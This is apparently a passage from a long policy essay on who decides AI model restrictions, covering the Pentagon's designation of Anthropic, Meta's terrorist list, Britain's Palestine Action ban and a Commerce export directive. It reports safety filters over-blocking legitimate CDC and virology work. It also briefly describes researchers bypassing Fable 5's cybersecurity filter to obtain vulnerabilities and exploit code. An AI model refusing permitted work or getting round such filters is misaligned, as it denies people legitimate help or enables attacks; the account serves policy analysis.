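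Lin also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, did it while negotiating the disputed contract. He explained that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had changed the rule. The rule matters in practice because someone in a difficult negotiation is badly placed to judge whether the other side is hostile or only stubborn.

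The statute also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures. He stated that none was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had looked. An obvious alternative was to use ordinary purchasing rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to make easy and Lin's ruling still allows. Unlike the judges in Hesai's case, Lin set the designation aside, because she found errors of substance as well as procedure.

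### The D.C. Circuit and the later hearing

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The 2018 Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. An agency head may delay both if an "urgent national security interest" demands immediate action, but must then provide them as soon as practicable. Hegseth claimed that urgency. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority held that this satisfied due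 process, and that any breach of the Act's notice rule was harmless because Anthropic had since "mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier challenge would have gone better.

Five weeks earlier, the same court had refused to assume that Hesai's reply would have made no difference. The cases can be partly reconciled, because Hesai had no chance to answer the new evidence before the decision became final, and the judges in its case could only guess what effect a reply would have had. The judges in Anthropic's case knew that Hegseth had received the company's reply and rejected it.

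But a reply that fails after a decision might have succeeded before it. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and called his decision final, so changing his mind would have meant retracting an accusation rather than just dropping a proposal. If a later reply's failure excuses the lack of an earlier one, an agency can cure almost any missed hearing by holding one afterwards and confirming its decision.

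The claim of urgency was also questionable. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei after the determination. In March, Anthropic cited the long transition period when it asked the court to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges refused in April, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The long transition does not disprove urgency, since replacing a system that forces are using takes time even when the danger is real, but it makes it harder to see why the Pentagon could not have waited a week or two for a letter.

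The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for the company's opinions on AI regulation.

### Whether "manipulate" requires bad intent

The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar words. The older one, which Lin applied, concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks, so an openly stated contract term did not qualify. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" who acts so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way a product works.

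Katsas read both key verbs in their plain dictionary sense. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. Anthropic controls Claude's design through training, partly to make Claude decline certain tasks. On this reading, it manipulates the product to deny a function, and its reasons are irrelevant because the definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

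Henderson had accepted the government's evidence in a similar case in 2010, when she thought the classified material alone was strong enough to keep an Iranian opposition group on the terrorist list. In this case she argued that the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", limit what "manipulate" can mean, and that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She concluded that the Act does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

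On the wording alone, the question is fairly close. Congress wrote "any person" in this law, although it had used "adversary" in the earlier one, and "maliciously" qualifies only one verb in the list. Both facts favour Katsas. But "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage", which suggests that the two are of the same kind, and they are not if "manipulate" just means "control". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threat supported a different reading.

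Henderson's argument about the consequences is stronger. Every software company controls how its product works and declines to offer some functions. If that is enough to meet the definition, it covers nearly every software company, and the real limits are the Secretary's own findings that exclusion is "necessary" and that no milder measure would work. The majority did not scrutinize the second finding closely, accepting that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. The State Department's terrorist list has a similar weakness, since judges will not review its national security criterion.

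CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling confuses ordinary licence terms with hostile acts. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that soldiers depend on the tool, and a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment can get people killed, whether its maker meant harm or acted on principle. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backed the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The risk is also a reason for the Pentagon to want Claude out of its contractors' military systems. It is a weaker reason to use a law about sabotage, when the Pentagon could have written the requirement into its contracts.

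At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao also stressed that AI models are unpredictable. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If this risk justified excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon would have to exclude its competitors as well.

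How much a hearing can help a company depends largely on the definition used. Under Lin's reading, proof that Anthropic has no back door into deployed models is central to the case. Under Katsas's, it hardly matters, because the company still trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A company can use a hearing to correct mistakes about what it did, but a hearing helps little if what the company openly does is enough to blacklist it.

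The two rulings are not strictly contradictory, because the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. In practice, Anthropic's position was much like that of IRISL, the Iranian shipping company that won under one EU definition and lost under a wider one, except that the Pentagon already had its wider definition available.

### When a refusal becomes evidence

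In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission. Disease researchers have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a safety filter may block, so this looks like the same kind of problem that later affected biologists using Fable 5.

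The government repeatedly cited the episode against Anthropic. Lin treated it as a mishap that the company had dealt with. She found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The D.C. Circuit gave such refusals more weight. In summarising its support for the risk finding, the majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The CDC's blocked prompts may well have been one of these occasions.

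The majority also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. It thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use, and media reports linked the exchange to the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to that use, and that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

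The CDC refusals are weak evidence about the military's own systems. The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software records risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The refusals do show that restrictions in Anthropic's models can interfere with official work, which is all Katsas's definition requires. The definition does not distinguish deliberate refusals from false positives, because both deny a function and the reason is irrelevant.

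If a filter wrongly blocks a government user's prompts, that user may now be able to cite the error in a case for excluding the supplier, whereas a biologist such as Joshua Quick can only complain. A developer that wants government business therefore has a strong incentive, largely unrelated to safety, to fix or remove filters for officials first, even if the filters block researchers outside government far more often.

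### Appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also says the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

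By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the panel's split and the tension between its decision and the Hesai ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

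In California, Lin's preliminary order had blocked the measures since March. The government appealed in April, and both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force until a higher court intervenes, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain even though Lin set aside the other designation.

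## Private companies that enforce government terrorist lists

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans everyone the US government lists as a terrorist from its platforms and limits what other users may say about them. American law makes it a crime to help a listed group, but not to praise one. Meta added the speech limits itself, and they affect users who have no part in the designation process. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide what their models may say about listed groups.

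### How Meta builds its list

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* divides banned groups into two tiers. Tier 1 covers terrorist, hate and large criminal organisations. Users may not glorify, support or claim to represent them, and Meta also removes mentions whose purpose is unclear. Tier 2 is mostly armed groups that fight soldiers and do not deliberately target civilians. Users may not glorify these groups' violence or raise money for them, but can mention them more freely.

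A group can enter the terrorist part of Tier 1 if the US government has listed it as terrorist or if it meets Meta's own definition. That definition covers groups that plan or back violence against civilians, or serious property damage linked to harming them, to coerce a population or government for a political, religious or ideological aim. Meta describes its definitions as "agnostic to region or ideology", which may be true of the one it wrote, but the US lists reflect American foreign policy.

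The Intercept's *Revealed* published a copy of the internal list in October 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. The list had more than 4,000 entries. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries cited the Treasury's list as their source, and many included passport and phone numbers found there. One of these entries was the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company. The Treasury may have had good reasons to sanction the company, but sanctions are often meant to pressure a foreign government, and they do not establish that praising the company would lead anyone to violence.

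Facebook replied that it went further than governments where they had neglected a threat. It had banned more than 250 white supremacist groups, while the UN, the EU and five national governments had together designated 13. A company that only copied official lists would miss most of these groups, which is a good reason for Meta to have its own definition. But this does not justify including entries copied from government lists when they fail to meet that definition.

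Facebook's 2021 rules for moderators also restricted objections to the list. Users could say that a listed person was not a threat, but could not say they "stand behind" someone they thought Facebook had listed wrongly. People campaigning to clear someone's name would probably say both.

Meta still keeps the list secret, according to its *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026. The company says publishing the list could create security and legal risks and help banned groups evade enforcement. Secrecy may help with groups that Meta's own staff have identified, since publication could warn a network before the company removes it, but it helps much less with names copied from lists that the US government publishes.

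Since 2024 a group that has changed its behaviour can come off Meta's list, but only if the US government does not list it. A group on the US list therefore cannot win an appeal to Meta until the government removes it, and many foreign groups have no right to a hearing before the government. Facebook users whose posts disappear are not on any list, so they have no listing to challenge.

### What the law requires

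Facebook's counterterrorism director defended the list by citing "a legal obligation to follow U.S. law". The relevant law bans "material support" for designated groups, and the Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American human rights organisation wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The Court held that Congress could make even this a crime, reasoning in part that help with peaceful activities can free a group's resources for violence.

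According to Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?*, the Court also ruled that a service counts as material support only if someone provides it in coordination with the group or at its direction. Someone who independently praises the PKK commits no crime under this law, and a platform that leaves the post up is not coordinating with the PKK.

Accounts run by a listed group are a harder case, because hosting one is arguably a service to the group. Just Security says prosecution is unlikely even then, noting that Twitter hosted Taliban officials, and for years Hamas and Hezbollah, without facing charges. A cautious lawyer might still advise against relying on that, since a later administration could decide to prosecute. But the risk of prosecution gives Meta little reason to remove ordinary users' praise of such groups. Removing it is Meta's own policy, which Meta has to justify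 by the harm the praise causes.

Calling a removal legally required also protects it from review. The Oversight Board, an outside panel Meta created to hear appeals about its moderation, cannot take a case if restoring the post could expose the company to criminal liability or government action.

AI developers may face somewhat more legal risk than platforms do. American courts have shielded platforms from private lawsuits over users' posts because the platforms supply only "neutral tools". A chatbot writes the text itself, so this protection may not cover it. A model that drafts a UN petition for a user who says the PKK asked for help does much what the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to do. The law punishes only knowing support, and it is unclear whether a developer counts as knowing what its model answers automatically. A developer would have a legal reason to refuse to draft the petition,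 but not to refuse a student who wants an essay on the PKK's demands.

### The exception that Facebook lost

In 2021 the Oversight Board ruled on an Instagram post that encouraged people to discuss the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the PKK. Facebook had removed the post as support for a dangerous person. The user appealed, and a second moderator upheld the removal.

The user then appealed to the Board, which took the case. According to the Board's decision, while Facebook was preparing its explanation, staff found internal guidance from 2017 that allowed people to discuss the conditions in which a listed person is held. Facebook had written it partly because of international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment. In 2018 it had "inadvertently not transferred" the guidance to a new review system, so moderators had worked without it for three years. Facebook restored the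 post in April 2021, and the Board later overturned the original removal.

The first appeal failed because the second moderator had the same incomplete rules as the first. Facebook discovered the mistake only when it had to justify the removal to someone outside the company. Neither the Board nor users could have found it by reading the published policy, which did not mention the exception.

Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago* reports that the Board made 12 recommendations. One was to publish error rates by region and language for the rules on praise and support, which could show whether moderators made more mistakes with Kurdish posts. Meta's public policy now explicitly allows discussion of listed people's human rights.

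An AI developer could lose an exception in the same way when it retrains a classifier. The written constitution might still permit questions about a prisoner's treatment, but the new training data might contain too few examples of them. Developers can guard against this by keeping a set of test requests for every exception and running them after each retraining.

### Narrower rules on praise and "shaheed"

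Meta has also narrowed some of its rules. Its ban on "praise" had covered far more than praise for violence. In an internal memo quoted by The Intercept (2023), the company admitted that this "catch-all" approach "also removes social and political discourse". Meta planned to distinguish mere references to a listed group from glorification of it. Its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* confirms that Meta changed the definition of "praise" after hearing that it was too broad.

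The Arabic word "shaheed" caused a similar problem. It is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it to honour someone killed in an accident or a crime. Meta removed posts that applied the word to anyone on its list, and in February 2023 it asked the Board whether to continue. Meta told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other.

In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a call to use one or a reference to an attack that Meta had put on its list. Meta accepted the main recommendation that July. The narrower rule should let families announce a death and reporters quote a funeral speech, but a moderator or classifier now has to read the rest of the post.

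Meta still removes a post about a Tier 1 group by default if the post does not make its purpose clear. Someone who shares a group's statement without a caption can break the policy even if they meant to warn others about it. This rule suits a company that has to judge billions of posts quickly, but a chatbot can ask the user what the text is for.

People may also say less than the written rules allow. Global Voices' *Facebook's 'Dangerous Individuals and Organizations' list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reports that some Oromo users complained they could not mention the Oromo Liberation Army. Facebook had listed it as a violent non-state actor, and its rules at the time allowed even praise of such groups' peaceful activities. Either moderators were removing too much or users had stopped trusting the rules to protect them.

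### How AI policies define extremism

The major AI developers' usage policies define prohibited conduct without naming a government list. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bars users from inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism and terrorism, and from supporting associated organisations. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services for terrorism or violence. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

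Under this wording, an Iranian tractor factory does not count as extremist just because the Treasury sanctions it. But a model still has to distinguish terrorist organisations from others. If someone asks for a tribute to a dead commander, the right response depends partly on what the commander's group has done. Without a published list, the model relies on what it learned in training, including how governments and newspapers describe the group, and may end up applying an unwritten list that nobody at the company has checked.

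A developer could test whether its model follows American terrorist lists by sending it the same requests with only the group's name changed, including some groups with similar records of violence but a different status under American law. If refusals matched the lists more closely than the records of violence, the model would in effect be enforcing the lists, whatever the usage policy said.

### The ban on Palestine Action

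Britain's ban on Palestine Action shows how uncertain a group's status can be. The group mainly targets the British subsidiary of Elbit, an Israeli arms company, and firms that do business with it. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, serious damage to property can be terrorism if it is meant to influence a government and advance a political cause. According to figures given to the Supreme Court and reported in The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), the authorities judged that three of the group's 385 actions over five years met this definition.

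On 20 June 2025 activists broke into an air force base and spray-painted two military planes. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, decided that day to ban their group, Palestine Action, after months of advice from officials. Parliament approved the order, which took effect on 5 July and made belonging to the group or supporting it a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. By the end of July 2026 police had arrested more than 3,000 people, some only for holding signs, and prosecutors had charged more than 1,200, according to the Associated Press' *UK police arrests dozens at protest supporting banned group Palestine Action* (2026). No court had yet convicted any of them.

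The High Court ruled the ban on Palestine Action unlawful in February 2026, for two reasons described in Public Law for Everyone's *The High Court’s judgment in the Palestine Action case* (2026). First, Cooper had not followed her own policy for choosing which eligible groups to ban. She counted the power to disrupt the group as a reason to ban it, but every ban brings that power, so it could not help her choose. Second, the judges found the ban disproportionate because so few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism.

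The Court of Appeal reversed both findings in June. Its *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) explains that the policy was never meant to limit what the Home Secretary could consider. The judges gave more weight to future risk than the High Court had. They described a covert organisation whose manual advised cells on "smashing stuff" with sledgehammers and whose actions were becoming more serious. They accepted that the ban would discourage some people from lawful protest, but thought the risk justified it.

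Neither court thought Cooper had to hear from the group before banning it. The High Court reasoned that consultation could be impractical or reveal sensitive information. Public Law for Everyone objects that this justifies exceptions in particular cases, not a rule for all of them. The objection is persuasive here, because Palestine Action had a publicly known co-founder, Huda Ammori, and Cooper announced the ban 12 days before it took effect, so asking for a reply in that time would not have revealed a secret. An American court would probably have required notice in a similar position.

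The Supreme Court agreed to hear Ammori's appeal only on whether Cooper had misapplied her policy and refused permission to appeal on free speech and association grounds, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026). The court heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved judgment, and the ban remains in force.

### What a filter should do during an appeal

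On the day of the High Court ruling in February, London's police announced that officers would gather evidence against people who expressed support for Palestine Action but would not arrest them at the time (Metropolitan Police's *Met response to High Court ruling on Palestine Action*). The court then left the ban in place until the appeal was over. The police reversed this policy on 25 March (Sheera, 2026, *Met Police Resumes Arrests for Palestine Action Supporters Despite High Court Ruling*), saying they had to "enforce the law as it is at the time" (Metropolitan Police's *Met issues revised position on Palestine Action support*).

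The ban should not change how an AI filter handles most requests. A plan for breaking into an arms factory was dangerous before the ban began in July 2025 and will still be dangerous if the Supreme Court lifts it. A summary of the judgments is harmless either way, and so is a letter to a member of parliament arguing, as three High Court judges concluded, that the ban is disproportionate.

The ban matters for only some requests, such as a recruitment leaflet, a fundraising appeal or wording for a placard. For these, a developer has good reason to follow the law in the user's country, even while the ban is under appeal. A British user who carried the placard could be arrested, so the model should decline and explain that risk. It should not describe the group's status as settled.

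A developer could hold off on permanent suspensions that depend only on a disputed designation, just as the courts postponed the protesters' cases while the Supreme Court considered the ban. It would need to record which refusals and strikes relied on the ban, so that it could reverse them if Ammori won. But it should not collect evidence for later use, as the police first did, because a file on everyone who asked for a slogan could expose those users to prosecution long after their chats.

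### When countries disagree

If a developer applied the strictest government's list everywhere, a ban in one country would restrict users in all the others. Governments also misuse the terrorist label or apply it in ways others dispute. In 2021 Israel designated six human rights groups as terrorist organisations, and Just Security asked whether Facebook would consider itself bound by the designation. A filter that followed every national list would have to treat the six groups' reports as terrorist material worldwide.

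Using the developer's own definition everywhere avoids this, but it can conflict with local law. Palestine Action may not be a terrorist group under Meta's definition, which covers property damage only when it is linked to death or serious harm to civilians. The group fits more easily into Meta's Tier 2, which includes groups that repeatedly attack infrastructure without such harm. But a British user who relied on Meta's definition could go to prison.

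A workable compromise is to use one definition of dangerous conduct for everyone and add national restrictions only where the law requires them. The notice to the user should name the country whose law applies, so that the user knows whom to challenge. Some conflicts would remain, because a government might ban a peaceful opposition party and demand that models refuse to discuss it. The developer would then have to decide whether to comply, fight the order in court or leave the market.

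The lists also change, sometimes quickly. During the fighting in Syria, Meta removed a video, posted by a self-described journalist, in which a commander of the armed group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham told government soldiers to defect, flee or be killed. The group took Damascus in December 2024. The United States revoked its terrorist designation in July 2025, but Britain kept its ban until October. A model trained before these events would still classify the country's new rulers as a banned group in both countries. Developers therefore need to keep designations outside the model, in a dated file that lists the country and any pending appeal and that staff can correct the same day.

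## Who should define the categories

When an AI developer applies Britain's ban on Palestine Action, it follows a decision that ministers and Parliament made. For biology, cyberattack and most other categories, the developer writes the definition itself, applies it and then hears the complaints. Official lists usually divide these jobs:

| List or filter | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | Who else reviews the result |
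|---|---|---|---|
| US list of terrorist organisations | Congress | Secretary of State | Federal appeals court |
| US list of Chinese military companies | Congress | Secretary of Defense | Federal courts |
| UN Al-Qaida and Islamic State list | Security Council | A committee of the same 15 governments | The Ombudsperson |
| EU's own sanctions lists | Member governments | Member governments | EU courts |
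| Meta's list of banned groups | Meta, partly copying US lists | Meta | Oversight Board, for users' posts |
| AI safety filters | The developer | The developer | Usually nobody |

The separation is sometimes weak. For example, EU governments widened their own criteria to relist Iran's state shipping company, though a court had at least ruled on the first listing.

Reviewers mostly decide whether a case fits the criteria. American judges, for instance, can choose between readings of a statute but cannot rewrite the statute. An outside reviewer would therefore do little for a virologist who objects to how a category is defined. It matters more to that virologist who writes the definition. The candidates are the developer, the government, a body of experts, the public and the organisation that deploys the model.

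### The developer

The developer knows most about what its model can do, and it can change a rule within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in June 2026 Fable 5's filter blocked requests to find software vulnerabilities. By September the company had redrawn the category to let Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic says this change is part of the reason its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Congress, by comparison, defined Chinese military companies in 1998 and was still amending the definition in 2024.

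The main objection to letting the developer define the categories is that it has its own interests. People would blame it for an attack that its model made possible, but hardly anyone would blame it for delaying a vaccine by a year, so it has a reason to block too much. The fear of losing customers gives it a reason to block less, but mostly when blocking affects a large group, so a company will probably notice complaints from programmers sooner than complaints from virologists.

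The public does not much trust companies with this kind of decision either. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. The question was about AI in general, and someone might trust a company to define a chemical hazard but not to decide the future of work. Still, Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on itself.

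Consulting outsiders, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its biology rules, adds expertise but does less to address the conflict of interest, because the company can ignore the advice.

### The government

A weapon made with an AI model's help could kill people who have never used an AI model. These people can't hold the developer to a contract or cancel a subscription, but they may be able to vote, which is the best argument for letting a government define the categories. Governments also have intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. In the same survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

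The main objection to letting a government define the categories is that it can use that power to punish. A federal judge found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic partly for its speech. The Commerce Department's action against the same company in June is a better test of whether a government should define them, because that dispute was about whether a safety filter was strict enough.

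### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

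Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the conflicting accounts of the incident. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

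The two sides may have disagreed partly about what the filter was for. Anthropic had deliberately given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had got only as far as this margin, where requests are probably harmless. A wider margin gives outsiders more chances to find a gap, but they cannot easily tell whether the gap leads to anything dangerous, especially if the developer has not published where the margin ends.

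#### Which rule the government published

The government published no rule explaining the decision. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it needs an export licence. Commerce can send one without the usual proposed rule and comment period. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

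The letter cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Neither provision specifies how strong a developer's filter must be. The concern about Russian and Chinese intelligence also does not obviously explain a ban that covered a Canadian accountant.

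Whether the law applied was also doubtful. For years Commerce had told industry that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's answer as a release of the model's technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some answers might themselves count as controlled information.

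A developer who studied every published rule on 11 June could not have predicted the letter of 12 June. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out that an executive order earlier that month had expressly rejected mandatory licensing for new AI models.

#### Who could contest it

Anthropic was able to negotiate, but its customers had fewer options. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the directive was lawful.

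Four House members, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department 12 questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence and standards the department had used, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Listed companies such as Hesai could find at least some of those answers in a statute.

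Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at a hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

#### What changed as a result

On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The controls stayed in place for everyone else and for Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

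By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a stricter classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government had therefore helped to redraw a category, and some of the burden fell on programmers, who had no say in the change. Programmers who objected could complain to Anthropic, which had acted under government pressure, but they had no published government rule to challenge.

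Maldonado (2026) makes a similar complaint about the settlement in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. The settlement left no published standard for what triggered the directive or what satisfied the government, so other developers could learn that Commerce might act but not how to avoid such action.

Commerce had a reasonable case for moving fast and keeping the technique secret. A public hearing on a serious weakness would alert attackers to it, and American courts let the Treasury freeze a charity's money before explaining why. But the models were offline within hours, so urgency does not explain why the government had not published its standard 18 days later. It could have described the level of risk it would not accept without describing the technique.

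#### Whether a statute would do better

Maldonado wants Congress to require written notice, time to fix the problem, deadlines and an appeal. Before restricting an American model, the government would also have to show that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. Under that test, the June directive would have depended on whether Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would create a special agency. Congress would define its powers, the agency would decide cases and courts would review its decisions. The government would carry the burden of proof, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline.

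Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. These proposals would fix most of what went wrong in June. But they mainly cover when a government may shut down a whole model, so a virologist would still not know which questions the filter should allow. Someone would have to write those rules in much more detail than a statute usually contains.

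The executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part, which makes the arrangement less voluntary than it sounds. Officials could also use it to influence a filter before launch, when users cannot see what has changed. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the government has repeatedly singled out one company. OpenAI's model also went through government reviews in June, which OpenAI called unsustainable, according to Axios. The pressure therefore extended beyond one company, although only Anthropic had to take its models offline.

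### A standards body

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. People from industry, universities and civil society groups wrote the taxonomy for its AILuminate safety benchmark, released in December 2024. The taxonomy has 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine.

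The argument for having a shared body define the categories is that developers face many of the same hazards and need the same technical knowledge to define them. Shared categories also let outsiders compare products and make it harder for one company to change a definition unnoticed. Meta based the categories in its open classifiers Llama Guard 2 and 3 on the MLCommons taxonomy.

The main objection is that a standard tends to be vague where its authors disagree. Most companies can accept "indiscriminate weapons" as a heading, but the virologist needs to know which experiments fall under it. AILuminate also grades systems by how often they give unsafe answers, so a developer can adopt the categories, refuse far too many requests and still score well. To protect users, a standard would have to test harmless requests too, as LatchBio did with its routine biology tasks.

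After the June directive, Anthropic began drafting a different kind of standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

These are sensible questions, and agreed answers might have shortened the argument in June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same. But Anthropic had just been the target of a directive about such a finding, and Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had reported it, so both companies have a stake in how the scale rates such findings. Maldonado would have Congress create a public rating system.

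Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts more than any other institution in the reported results, but someone has to choose the experts. A panel of biosecurity specialists and a panel of working virologists would probably define the biology category differently, even if they agreed on every fact about the pathogens.

### The public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, tried letting the public write a model's rules. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it.

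About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it did about as well on language and math tests as one trained on the company's rules, and showed less social bias. The exercise had a small lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from it, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

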